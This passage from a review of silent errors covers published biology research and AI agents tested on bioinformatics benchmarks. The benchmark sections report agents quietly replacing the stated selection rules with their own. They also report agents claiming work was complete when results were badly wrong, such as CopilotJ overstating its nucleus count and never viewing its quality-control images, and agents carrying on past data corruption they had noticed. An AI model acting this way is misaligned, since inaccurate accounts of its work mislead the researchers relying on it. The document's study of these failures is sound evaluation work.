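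Whether one wrong label matters depends on the research question. Toker and colleagues concede that a single mix-up is unlikely to change the conclusions of a large study much. But *Consensus Pituitary Atlas* (2026), which combined public data on the mouse pituitary gland, had to correct the recorded sex of five samples. Two of them came from a study of how a high-fat diet affects males and females differently, so the mislabeled variable was the one under investigation.

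### Faults of statistical method

A wrong background set doesn't produce visibly odd values in a spreadsheet, so an auditor has to read the methods section to find it. Wijesooriya and colleagues examined 235 enrichment analyses in 186 papers from a random sample of open-access papers published in 2019. The papers described an appropriate background for only 8 of the 197 analyses that compared a gene list with one. They reported correcting for testing many pathways at once in 119 (54%) of the 221 analyses that used a statistical test. Only 35 of the 235 analyses (15%) had none of the major problems on the team's list.

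The other 85% were not necessarily false. Most of the papers with a background problem didn't specify which background they had used, and some may have used the right one. The audit therefore combines the rates of faulty analysis and poor reporting, which readers can rarely separate using the published papers. Only three of the 47 analyses run from scripts came with a link to the code.

Wijesooriya and colleagues tested how much the faults can matter, using data from liver cells exposed to high glucose. Without correction for multiple tests, 39% of the pathways found significant with their gene-list method would have been included in error. They also scored a larger set of 1,630 analyses and found no useful relationship between quality and journal rank or citation count. Bora and colleagues, from the same group, put the number of papers that use enrichment analysis at about 10,000 a year.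 They still described the mistakes as common in 2026 but did not measure a new rate.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) is the source of the most cited figures on data leakage. It compiles 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's predictive models. The reviews covered 17 fields and reported leakage affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In 23 of the 41 papers covered by the list's genomics review, researchers had used the test data to help choose features, such as genes.

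Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported errors, so their totals are not error rates. The totals omit fields without such papers, and they call their count a lower bound. Error rates within single reviews vary widely. A neuroimaging review found errors in 18 of 122 papers, and a law review found them in 156 of 171.

Leakage can account for much of a model's apparent success. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues tested models on one set of brain scans and changed only how the data were split. Accuracy was 94% when slices of the same person's scan could fall into both the training and the test data, and 66% when each person's slices were kept together on one side. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (2026) covers 95 papers on detecting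 schizophrenia from brain waves. Of the 119 evaluations in those papers, 74 had leakage, 25 had none, and the rest gave too little detail to judge. The median best accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without, but these figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

A recent audit, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026), is much more favorable. It rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, and nearly all of them described how they had divided their data. However, the reviewers relied on what the papers reported, which can miss leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran published models that predict civil wars, they found leakage in all four papers that claimed an advantage for complex models over a simple, decades-old method. The advantage disappeared when they corrected the errors, none of which could have been found by reading the papers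 alone. The audit's low-risk ratings could mean that researchers have learned from the earlier criticism, but the code in those 85 studies may not have followed the sound procedures they described.

### Notebooks run a second time

Another kind of audit reruns published code. A Jupyter notebook stores code together with its output, so anyone can compare old results with new ones. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected 27,271 notebooks linked to biomedical papers and installed the required software for 10,388 of those written in Python. Only 1,203 of these ran to the end. The new results matched the old ones in 879 and differed in 324.

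Nearly nine in ten of these notebooks stopped with an error, usually because a software package or data file was missing, so such figures are weak evidence that most scientific code is wrong, though people often quote them that way. The 324 notebooks that finished with different results (27% of those that ran through) are closer to silent errors, but even their causes may be harmless. Only one of the 324 came with a list of the software packages it needed, whereas many of the notebooks with matching results had such a list. Samuel and Mietchen suspect that different package versions explain much of the disagreement. Other possible causes are random numbers, changing online data and cells that the author had run in a different order.

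Two audits from 2026 also found that few notebooks fully reproduced their original results. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) reran 443 of the notebooks after automatically rebuilding the software each one seemed to need. Installation failures fell sharply, but only 59 notebooks ran without errors and 15 matched the original output in full. About a quarter of the 443 contained code, such as random sampling, that can give different output on every run. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 notebooks from 2024 *Nature* papers, with up to an hour spent on each trying to fix errors by hand. Two were fully reproducible, and eleven failed because data files were missing.

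A rerun that matches the original result doesn't prove the analysis was correct either, because a silent error can recur on every run. For example, a notebook that uses the whole genome as its background set will return the same inflated list of pathways each time.

The audits count faults without following them into later research. Three well-known cases show what happened when the fault did change the finding.

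### The Duke cancer signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported in *Nature Medicine* that gene activity could predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. For each drug, they picked out genes whose activity differed between sensitive and resistant cancer cells grown in the laboratory. These genes formed the drug's "signature", which they would compare with a patient's tumor.

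Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method and asked Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two statisticians there, to look into it. The paper didn't describe the method in enough detail to follow, so the two worked backwards from the public data and the published results to infer what the Duke team had done. They called this forensic bioinformatics, and it took them well over a thousand hours.

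Several of the errors were clerical. The published gene lists were shifted by one row, so each entry named the gene next to the one the software had selected. For some drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed, which would steer patients toward the treatment least likely to help them. Some test samples appeared more than once, and a few of these were labeled sensitive in one place and resistant in another. The gene list for cisplatin included measurements that the study's chip could not have made.

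Baggerly and Coombes published their first criticism in 2007. The Duke team corrected some details but maintained that the method worked. Duke had meanwhile begun three clinical trials that used the signatures to choose patients' treatment and enrolled more than 100 people. In 2009, the two statisticians described the errors in five case studies in *The Annals of Applied Statistics*. Duke then suspended the trials, but restarted them after an internal review. The trials ended in 2010, after a newsletter revealed that Potti had falsely claimed a Rhodes scholarship. *Nature Medicine* retracted the paper in January 2011, more than four years after publication, and other journals retracted several related papers.

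In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had falsified data, including the labels recording how patients had responded, so the case was not purely one of accident. A reversed label looks the same in a file whether someone reversed it by mistake or on purpose, and Baggerly and Coombes could establish only that the labels were wrong.

### Geoffrey Chang's protein structures

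Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, published the structure of MsbA in *Science* in 2001. MsbA belongs to a large family of proteins that move molecules across cell membranes. Some of these proteins pump drugs out of cancer cells and bacteria. Four more papers on MsbA and another transporter followed.

Chang's group used X-ray crystallography, which works out a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. The scattered rays come in pairs, and small differences within each pair show which of two mirror-image structures is correct. A program the laboratory used to process its data swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference and produced a mirror image of the true map. The team then fitted the protein chain to that map. The resolution was too coarse to show that the protein's coils twisted the wrong way.

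The error stood for five years. Other researchers cited the 2001 paper hundreds of times, and some whose laboratory experiments contradicted it had trouble getting their results published. In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, in Zurich, published a quite different structure for a related bacterial protein. Chang rechecked the group's work to find out why and traced the discrepancy to the program. Chang retracted five papers from *Science* and other journals (Buntz, 2025, *Software broke scientific reproducibility. AI hallucinations made it worse*).

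Rerunning Chang's program on the same data would have reproduced the same wrong structure. The error came to light only through an independent experiment, and locating it required the group's own records.

### The cancer microbiome study

In March 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that tumors carry distinctive mixtures of microbes. They had searched about 18,000 samples from 33 types of cancer for bacterial and viral DNA and RNA. Models trained on the results could tell cancers apart with almost perfect accuracy, in some cases from blood alone. Members of the team founded a company to develop a diagnostic test.

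Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues reanalyzed the raw sequencing reads for three of the cancers. They removed human sequences more thoroughly and compared the remaining reads with a cleaner collection of microbial genomes. Most of the supposed bacteria disappeared. The original team's reference database included unfinished bacterial genomes contaminated with human DNA, so the software had counted millions of human reads as bacterial.

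The second fault explained the models' accuracy. The original team had normalized the counts to remove differences between laboratories. This step gave each cancer type its own artificial pattern, even for microbes with no reads, and the models learned to recognize these patterns. One of the strongest markers for a cancer of the adrenal gland was a virus known from shrimp. Its raw count was zero in nearly every sample, but its normalized values set that cancer apart from the others.

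Gihawi and colleagues published their full reanalysis in 2023 and counted more than a dozen other studies that had used the same data. In August 2023, AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentioned a 2020 oncology paper in *Nature*, almost certainly the one they reanalyzed, that had gathered over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage. Poore, Knight and colleagues disputed the criticism and published further analyses defending their conclusions. *Nature* retracted their paper in June 2024, more than four years after publishing it.

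### What the audits leave out

An audit can find only what leaves a trace in the published record, and each method has its own blind spot.

| Fault | Trace that auditors look for | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted gene names | Dates or numbers in a column of genes | Names that dropped out before the authors saved the file |
| Mislabeled samples | Sex-specific genes that contradict the label | Swaps between people of the same sex |
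| Wrong background set | The description in the methods section | A wrong choice that the authors never described, or described incorrectly |
| Data leakage | The reported order of the steps | Leakage that appears only in the code |
| Unstable results | New output that differs from the old | Any error that recurs on every run |

These audits also give no rate for shifted coordinates, reversed comparisons or confounded batches. Chang's error would have passed all of them.

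The counts are also too high because many of the errors change nothing important. The 987 spreadsheets that Ziemann and colleagues confirmed as faulty contained 23,861 corrupted names, an average of 24 per file, in lists that may include thousands of genes. In 166 of those files, however, the original names could not be recovered because no other column identified the gene. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the argument that such errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, but reply that they matter mainly as a symptom of work that is hard to check. Princeton University's list includes a similar caution about leakage, that a claim may be true even if the evidence for it is faulty.

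A silent error, in the strict sense, must materially change the result. None of the large audits measured whether the faults they found did so, which would have required repeating each analysis correctly and comparing the conclusions. Baggerly and Coombes and Gihawi and colleagues each did this for a single line of research, and it took great effort. The audits therefore show that faults able to cause silent errors are common in published work, but the share of published findings that these faults overturn is unknown.

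### A baseline for agents, not a forecast

These percentages are not directly comparable to an agent's error rate on a test, because they measure errors at a different stage. Authors and peer reviewers have already checked a published paper, so its error rate includes only the errors that remain. An agent's first answer has usually had no outside check.

The formula for errors that survive checking, *e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *ec*), can be turned around to estimate the rate before it. If a share *r* of published analyses is wrong and checking catches a share *c* of errors, the original rate was

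*e* = *r* / (1 − *c* + *rc*).

With illustrative values of *r* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, *e* is one third. An agent that got 30% of its first attempts wrong would then have a higher error rate than the published record, but a slightly lower one than the people who produced that record had before anyone checked their work.

Agents will probably also make a different mix of errors than people do. They work mostly in Python and R, and Abeysooriya and colleagues point out that these languages do not convert gene names to dates as spreadsheets do. An agent does not make copying errors from fatigue, and it can compare *XIST* expression with the recorded sex of every sample in a few lines of code. But the files it downloads can still contain other people's clerical errors, and it cannot prevent tubes from being mixed up in a laboratory.

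There is less reason to expect agents to use better methods than people do. Language models learned to write analysis code largely from public repositories, tutorials and papers, where the faults in these audits are often normal practice. If only 8 of 197 published enrichment analyses describe a suitable background set, a model that reproduces the most typical analysis won't describe one either. But the training data also includes software manuals and articles that warn against this omission. We can't tell from human error rates whether an agent will follow common practice or expert advice, and this may differ between models.

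Even if agents made errors at the same rate as people, their errors could be worse because many analyses could share the same one. Different laboratories make different mistakes, so they have some chance of contradicting one another, as Dawson and Locher's structure contradicted Chang's. Chang's group used one program for five papers, and all five had the same sign error. If thousands of researchers use the same model and it habitually picks the wrong background set, their analyses could agree with one another because they are all wrong in the same way.

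## Benchmark tests: how often agents' results differ from known answers

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and compares the results with reference answers. Nobody checks the agents' work before it is scored, so the scores are evidence about *e*, the share of all analyses that contain an error. On the longer biology benchmarks of 2026, even the best models scored about 0.3 to 0.65 out of 1. The lost points come from silent errors, unfinished runs, misnamed columns and faults in the answer keys.

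### Where the reference answers come from

A benchmark can use a published study as its reference answer by giving the agent the study's raw data and comparing the agent's output with the published tables. The data have all the irregularities of a real experiment. However, the published result may be wrong, and a competent analyst might have reached a somewhat different one.

The alternative is to simulate the data. The designers write a program that generates measurements from a known cause, add defects such as faulty calibration samples, and work out what a sound analysis should recover. They can be much surer of the right answer, but the data contain only the problems they thought to include.

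Li and Ho (2026) argue in *GeneBench-Pro* that published studies make poor answer keys for long analyses. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance at each step of making a defensible choice that the designers hadn't considered and that changes the final result. After three steps, 27% of flawless analyses would be marked wrong (1 − 0.9³), and after six steps, 47% would be. The 10% is only an illustration, but scores would fall as analyses got longer even if agents never made a mistake. Li and Ho therefore simulate their data and check that reasonable cutoffs all lead to an accepted answer and that plausible but wrong analyses do not.

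Designers who prefer real data can reduce the problem by telling the agent which method to use. The test then measures how well the agent carries out a plan, but no longer whether it would have chosen a sound one.

### Rebuilding published studies

Koch and colleagues took this approach in BixBench3, which they released in August 2026. Each of its 20 tasks specifies the tools, settings, comparisons and filters used in a published study, and the agent must reproduce the study's results from the raw data. The tasks require 138 output files in total, from count tables to lists of enriched pathways. Thirteen models each attempted every task once.

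A program scores each file from 0 to 1 by multiplying several measures of agreement. For a count table, it checks whether the agent has the right genes and samples, and similar values. The gene and sample checks use the F1 score, which combines the share of expected items that the agent found with the share of the agent's items that were expected. Because the measures are multiplied, a table can fail even when each one is above the pass mark of 0.80. For example, a table that scores 0.93 for genes, 1 for samples and 0.85 for values gets 0.93 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.79.

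Koch and colleagues based the pass mark on expert ratings. Specialists compared 25 files made by the model GLM 5.2 with the published versions and rated them from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that the differences did not change the main interpretation. The files rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark. Unless all those files had the same score, some of them scored below 0.80, so the test fails some results whose biological meaning is intact.

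It can also pass results that contain a silent error. The check on values uses Lin's concordance coefficient,

ρ = 2σ_xy / [σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²],

where *x* and *y* are the published and the agent's values, μ is an average, σ² a variance and σ_xy the covariance. Suppose an agent reports fold changes as natural logarithms when the reference uses base 2, the kind of mix-up found in the airway study's table. Every value is then 0.693 times what it should be. If the fold changes average zero, the coefficient is 2 × 0.693/(1 + 0.693²), or 0.94, and a table with the right genes would pass. Grading a gene list only by its members would also miss a reversed comparison.

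GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48, meaning that on average 48% of its files for a task passed. Kimi K3 followed with 0.47, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46. With one attempt per task, differences this small are weak evidence of which model is best. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored lowest, at 0.00.

Average scores fell from 0.37 for tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data to 0.34 for 50 to 100 GB and 0.10 for more than 100 GB. Koch and colleagues suggest that longer work gives early errors more time to accumulate. Computing limits may also explain part of the drop, because every run had the same computer and a 24-hour limit, and some attempts used all of that time. An agent that runs out of time leaves files missing, so the failure is visible.

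The number of analysis steps had a less regular effect. The average pass rate was 0.30 for files made directly from the raw data, 0.44 for files two steps away and 0.24 for files three or more steps away. Early errors carrying forward would not alone explain why the middle group did better than the first, so the files probably differ in how hard they are to match. A count table has to agree on thousands of values, whereas slightly different counts can still lead to nearly the same table of changed genes.

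OmicsBench also draws its answers from published studies, but it poses the analysis as a conversation. Each of its 97 tasks is a series of requests, 662 in all, and later requests build on earlier answers. Shaked and Nagisetty tested 12 models and gave partial credit, so a gene list with half the right members still earned something. Without feedback, average scores ran from 0.43 for Grok 4.3 to 0.57 for Claude Opus 5. (Telling agents that an answer had failed and letting them retry added 0.09 to 0.13.)

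Partial credit makes these results look better than BixBench3's. Among questions that were not multiple choice, only 15% to 24% of first answers reached a score of 0.7, the level that Shaked and Nagisetty treat as acceptable. Scores fell by 0.06 to 0.12 between the first request and the second, and were lower on requests that depended on earlier answers. Li and Ho's argument applies here too, because a defensible early choice can make a later answer differ from the answer key.

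### Agents that apply their own selection rule

OmicsBench gives the most detailed account of how wrong answers arise. In one of its tasks, the agent must use human kidney data to find the 15 genes whose activity rises most in a rare type of cell. The instructions specify which genes to test, the significance threshold and the formula for ranking the genes. An agent that ranks them by *p*-value instead will still return 15 genes from a real analysis, but many may be the wrong ones.

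Shaked and Nagisetty had Claude Opus 5 describe every failed attempt at a sample of 150 requests, then used software to group similar descriptions. They found twelve kinds of failure that together covered 42% of the failed attempts, and the rest were mostly one-off mistakes.

In the largest family, with 37% to 55% of a model's grouped failures, agents submitted too much. Some returned every gene that passed a threshold when the request was for a short list of distinctive ones. In the next largest, with 22% to 34%, agents replaced the stated criterion with their own. They added extra cutoffs, for example, or tested only a list of candidate genes that they had written themselves. If the 42% held for every model, these replacements would make up about 9% to 14% of all failures. (The ranges exclude Grok 4.3, which wrote the answer from memory in half of its grouped failures.)

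One of the two habits is easier to notice than the other. A user who wanted a short list can see that 400 genes are too many. But if an agent tests only familiar genes, the list may have the expected length and contain names a biologist would recognize. Nothing in it shows that the agent ignored the rest of the genome. Using uncorrected *p*-values, another failure in the study, produced several times too many significant genes. A user who didn't know how many to expect would probably accept them.

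Most OmicsBench failures included an answer. Stopping without a usable answer made up at most 5% of the failure types that the judging model assigned for every model except Grok 4.3, where it was 13%. Low scores on this benchmark therefore reflect silent errors more closely than low scores on BixBench3, where unfinished work was common among the worst runs. But the judge was a language model, and Shaked and Nagisetty tested only whether it assigned the same failure types on a second reading, not whether human experts would have agreed with them.

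### Simulated data with hidden defects

GeneBench-Pro, which OpenAI published in June 2026, has 129 simulated problems. The agent receives data files, a short description and a quantity to estimate, but no method. Each problem has 3 to 13 points (median six) at which a plausible wrong choice changes the answer.

One problem concerns screening for an inherited disease. A couple can have an affected child only if both partners carry a harmful variant of a gene called *DRX1*, and the risk for each pregnancy is then 1 in 4. The agent has to estimate the risk for a couple in which one partner has tested negative. Let *f* be the share of carriers in that person's population and *s* the share of carriers the test detects. If the test never gives a false positive, the chance that a person with a negative result is still a carrier is

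*f*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *fs*).

This is the same formula as for errors that survive checking, with carriers in place of wrong analyses. Multiplying the result by the share of carriers among possible partners and by 1/4 gives the couple's risk.

The hard part is finding the right inputs. The calibration samples show that the test often misses one type of deletion in people of African ancestry. With illustrative values of *f* = 0.1 and a detection rate of *s* = 0.6, the remaining risk is 4.3%. An agent that averaged the detection rate over all populations might use *s* = 0.9 and get 1.1%, about a quarter of the correct value. A similar stretch of DNA can also be mistaken for the deletion. In addition, only some possible partners have test results, and they are not typical of the full list. Mishandling any of these inputs gives a believable probability and no error message.

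An attempt passes only if every requested number is close enough to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 3.7% with reasoning turned off. Its more expensive Pro version passed 31.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% for GPT-5.5 and 4.9% for GPT-5.2. The best result from another company was 16.0%, by Claude Opus 4.8. At its best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.2% of the problems at least half the time and never solved 45.7% of them.

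These pass rates are low partly by design. The designers tested draft problems on current models and revised them, and OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes using its own leading models to make the problems harder. Agents will fail more often on problems full of deliberate traps than in typical laboratory work. The rates are also out of date, because companies have released stronger models since June, when OpenAI wrote that models might nearly master the benchmark by the end of the year.

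### Noticing a warning sign without acting on it

Li and Ho read the explanations that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave for selected attempts. In many failures, the agent noticed a sign of a problem but treated it as a minor cleanup task when it should have changed the analysis.

In one problem, an instrument measures a protein through six of its fragments, and a person's genes can distort the reading of individual fragments. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both removed four bad calibration runs and corrected for differences between batches. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol compared how each fragment varied with the gene variant under study, found two that disagreed with the others, and averaged the remaining four. Another problem was to estimate how a drug affects survival when patients' test results influence who starts the drug. GPT-5.5 accounted for when each patient began treatment,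 but not for the influence of the test results. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected for that influence by weighting patients differently.

Errors in reports like GPT-5.5's are hard to catch because the reports describe real precautions. A reader who sees that the agent checked the calibration and removed bad runs may assume it was careful throughout. The evidence that agents notice problems without acting on them comes from examples that Li and Ho chose, and they give no figure for how often this happens. One of their outside reviewers, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, had a somewhat different impression, that agents "aren't cautious enough about data issues". Agents may also overlook some defects altogether.

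### Why scores are higher on short problems

Agents do much better when a problem is small and clearly defined. CompBioBench has 100 separate problems, which Koch and colleagues report that models finished in 11 to 18 minutes on average. An attempt at BixBench3 took 6.8 hours. Nair and colleagues, who built CompBioBench, titled their 2026 paper *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*. The original BixBench of 2025 also used short analyses, and Koch and colleagues note that models can now complete many steps of that size in a row.

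A model can score high on short problems and low on long ones without being less skilled at the individual decisions in the long ones. If a model made each important decision correctly 81% of the time, it would solve 81% of problems that require one such decision, but only 28% (0.81⁶) of those that require six. That 28% is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro, where the median problem requires six decisions. Real decisions vary in difficulty and aren't independent, so the 81% is not an estimate of the model's skill.

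Scores also depend on how much guidance the request gives. FlowBench tested whether 23 models could plan an analysis. *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, by FlowBench co-author acribbs, reports that most models scored at or near 100% when the request named the tools, but all scored between 44% and 57% when it gave only the biological goal. Part of that drop may reflect the grading, since a plan had to match one of the tool combinations the designers had approved in advance.

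However, a good plan does not guarantee a correct result. In *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested eight older models, from GPT-4o to Grok3-beta, on 50 tasks and found no significant correlation between the quality of an agent's plan and how well it completed the task. Results from BixBench3 suggest the same, because its prompts name the tools and settings, yet the best model failed about half the files.

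*BIABench* tested the effect of guidance on 16 image-analysis tasks from published studies. Two models received either a biologist's short request or a detailed protocol by an expert in image analysis. The protocol changed each model's average score by no more than about 0.01, but scores on some tasks changed much more. With the protocol, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.32 to 0.94 at tracking bacteria but fell from 0.83 to 0.42 at counting cells.

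### How one agent reversed a finding

Six agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 0.50 and 0.65 on *BIABench*. The best of them scored 0.85 or more on some routine tasks with two-dimensional images. On the hardest task, counting small bright spots inside cell nuclei in three-dimensional images, no agent averaged more than 0.05.

CopilotJ, an agent that operates the image-analysis program Fiji, was attempting this task when it reported 1,609 nuclei but delivered 266. It received 27 stacks of images of cells containing either the normal form of a protein linked to cancer or one of two mutant forms. The agent had to outline each nucleus, count the spots inside it where the protein had gathered, and compare the three groups.

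CopilotJ ran 14 Fiji scripts and 7 pieces of Python code. For each stack, it saved a quality-control image with its outlines drawn over the cells. Its last validation step also gave 1,609 nuclei, but that step counted the nuclei in an intermediate result rather than in the final table, and CopilotJ never compared the two.

The final table had a median of 10 nuclei per stack, compared with 85 in the reference. The software probably merged neighboring nuclei into single objects. Merging also affects the spot counts, because an outline around several nuclei contains all their spots.

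| Average spots per nucleus | Normal protein | Mutant 3DBDmut | Mutant C129A/H144A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopilotJ | 94 | 199 | 29 |
| Reference | 36 | 23 | 12 |

In the agent's figures, the 3DBDmut mutation doubles the number of spots, but in the reference it reduces them by about a third. Merging could have caused the reversal if it was worse in the 3DBDmut images, perhaps because those cells were more crowded. A laboratory that relied on the table might have studied why the mutation makes the protein gather more, when it actually makes it gather less.

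The agent made 27 quality-control images, covering every stack, but never opened them. They probably showed outlines around groups of nuclei, which would have exposed the problem. Anyone reading the log would see that the agent had made the images and could easily assume it had looked at them.

Codex, a different agent running the same model, made a less obvious error on the same task. It put the three groups in the right order but found an average of only 1.2 spots per normal nucleus, against 36 in the reference. It reported a reduction of about 91% for the second mutant, while the reference averages imply about 67%. Its settings kept isolated spots but discarded the dense clusters that contained most of the spots. One could defend a narrow definition of a spot, but not these settings, because Codex never checked them against the images.

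The quality of an agent's procedure gave little indication of whether its result was right. An expert cell biologist reviewed 20 runs against a checklist of good practice, and the five runs with outcome scores below 0.1 still earned between 0.74 and 0.82 for procedure. One good run also did not mean the next would be good, since the scores of three identical attempts differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of agent-task pairs.

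### Why a failed test item is not always a silent error

An agent can fail a benchmark item for reasons unrelated to silent errors, so subtracting the benchmark score from 1 does not give the rate of silent errors. For BixBench3's best model, that subtraction gives 52%.

| Reason for a lost point | Example | Silent error? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished run | A required file is missing | No, the user can see the gap |
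| Wrong format | The columns have the wrong names | Usually not, as the values may be right |
| Defensible choice | The agent uses another valid method | No |
| Faulty answer key | The reference calculation contains a mistake | No |
| Disclosed change | The agent replaces a tool and says so | No, the user knows |
| Undisclosed wrong analysis | The agent tests only genes it chose itself | Yes, if it materially changes the result |

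Format errors greatly lowered Claude Opus 5's score in BixBench3. On three tasks, it broke the rules for output files, for example by replacing the required column names with the names of plant varieties, and the grading program treated those columns as missing. Its published averages imply a score of about 0.13 on these tasks, compared with about 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding the three tasks would have moved Claude Opus 5 from seventh place to second, with 0.455 against 0.458 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

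Unfinished work was also common among BixBench3's failures. In the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts, agents stopped early twice as often as in the full set and got stuck repeating a failed command 2.2 times as often. Using the right method with the wrong settings, which is much closer to a silent error, was less common in that quarter than elsewhere. An agent has to get fairly far into an analysis to make such a mistake, so a better agent could make more silent errors even while crashing less.

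Tool outages, rather than agent mistakes, caused some of the failures in OmicsBench. Two of the groups of failed attempts that Shaked and Nagisetty found there, totaling 379 attempts, came from outages. That is roughly 9% of the failures they analyzed, based on the shares they report. They left both groups out of their list of failure types, but the attempts had still scored below the acceptable level.

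Answer keys can be wrong even when the data are simulated. Outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems for GeneBench-Pro. One reference solution was described as using a standard method for comparing the genetics of two traits, but it used a different calculation. In another problem, a faulty formula made the simulated children too genetically unlike their parents. A third key would have rejected a valid way of handling uncertain ancestry. Li and Ho corrected these problems before the final tests and withdrew two others as beyond repair. The experts did not review 47 of the 129 problems in the final set. If the same share of those were beyond repair, about one would be, which is too few to change the pass rate much, though smaller faults could be more common.

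Answer keys taken from published papers have had no comparable correction, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that BixBench3 inherits any mistakes in its source studies. Given the share of published enrichment analyses with major problems, if a prompt leaves the choice of background set open, an agent could lose points for choosing a better one than the original researchers did.

The scores also do not reflect what the agent told the user. BixBench3 required every agent to write a methods file listing substitutions, skipped steps and failed commands, but a wrong table gets the same score whether or not the agent disclosed the problem there. In GeneBench-Pro, agents could express doubt in a short explanation that accompanied each answer, but the explanation did not count toward the score either.

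Li and Ho excluded GeneBench-Pro runs that ended in technical or format errors, which were fewer than 1% of the total. The 71% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that failed were therefore nearly all complete answers with at least one wrong number. This is strong evidence that agents can produce finished but wrong analyses, though the problems were designed to mislead them.

*BIABench* comes closest to counting silent errors, because it records how agents described their worst results. GPT-5.6 Sol delivered the required files in 136 runs in Claude Code, Codex and Biomni. Eleven of those runs scored below 0.1, and 10 of the 11, or about 7% of the 136, ended with a message claiming that the work was complete. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, since a run that scored 0.3 or 0.5 could also contain a mistake that changed its conclusion. For CopilotJ, *BIABench* counted claims from a summary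 written by the harness, so it missed the claim about 1,609 nuclei.

The estimated share of accepted analyses that are wrong depends heavily on which error rate is used. If checking catches half of all errors, a starting rate of 52% leaves about 35% of accepted analyses wrong, while 7% leaves less than 4%. The 52% figure includes many failures that are not silent errors, and the 7% figure includes only the most extreme silent errors.

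## Planted-fault tests: whether agents notice bad data and incomplete tool output

A benchmark score does not show whether the agent noticed a problem or warned the user about it, even when the benchmark contains hidden defects, as GeneBench-Pro does. Planted-fault tests come closest to measuring this. Testers damage the data themselves, or choose a database query they suspect returns an incomplete answer, and then check the agent's log and report for any sign that it noticed the problem.

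An agent can notice a fault, disclose it to the user, and stop or change the analysis, and it may do one of these without the others. For example, it may mention corrupted data only in its log, which few users open, or it may tell the user about the problem but carry on and produce a worthless result. An error is silent if the agent neither repairs the damage nor tells the user. If an agent notices a share *n* of faults and discloses a share *d* of those, a share 1 − *nd* goes unreported. If *n* and *d* were both 0.7, for example, 51% of faults would go unreported.

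### Corrupted files and decoys

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex harness on ten common analyses, each with some input files deliberately corrupted. The agent recognized the corruption in seven of them.

| Planted corruption | Tasks | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of DNA letters replaced by N, for "unknown", and all quality scores set to zero | 6 | Noticed in all six; stopped early in one and carried on in at least four |
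| Every entry in a single-cell count table set to 777 | 1 | Noticed and stopped |
| A results table with constant, uninformative values | 1 | Missed it |
| 1,600 extra As scattered through bacterial genomes | 1 | Missed it |
| Scrambled records of a family | 1 | Missed it |

The faults it caught were obvious. Software can do little with reads in which 90% of the letters are unknown, and a table containing only 777s looks wrong at a glance. Files with the three faults it missed still loaded normally. Fa and colleagues think a person would usually spot faults of this kind. That seems right for the constant table, but nobody would find the stray As by scrolling through a genome.

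The scrambled records belonged to a family of 17 in which three siblings have cystic fibrosis. The disease is recessive, so a person falls ill only with two faulty copies of the gene. The agent had to search the family's DNA for a variant that all three patients carry in two copies and their healthy relatives do not, so it needed to know which DNA belonged to whom. The request named the three patients and the scrambled metadata contradicted it, so the agent could have noticed the conflict. It continued and produced incorrect results. A wrong variant from such a search looks like a right one because both have a position, a gene name and a predicted effect.

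In three of the runs that continued despite a warning, the agent looked for a way around the damage, such as a different analysis or a reference file from the internet. One of these tasks was to find new mutations in two evolved lines of *E. coli*, and the damaged reads came from their ancestor. If an agent used a public reference genome instead of the ancestor, mutations the ancestor already had could look new. The agent was instructed to derive missing or ambiguous inputs with other tools, which may have encouraged these workarounds.

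Fa and colleagues also added a decoy file to each task, and the agent used the decoy in two of them. In one, the agent had to find the genes that four *Micrococcus* bacteria share, and the decoy was an *E. coli* genome. The agent's code loaded every file whose name ended in ".genomic.fna", a common shortcut that works when the folder contains only the relevant genomes. Because the code also loaded the decoy, a gene had to be present in *E. coli* too to count as shared, so the list could omit genes that all four *Micrococcus* genomes contain. In the other task, the agent had to identify the bacteria in environmental samples but searched the decoy, a database of viruses.

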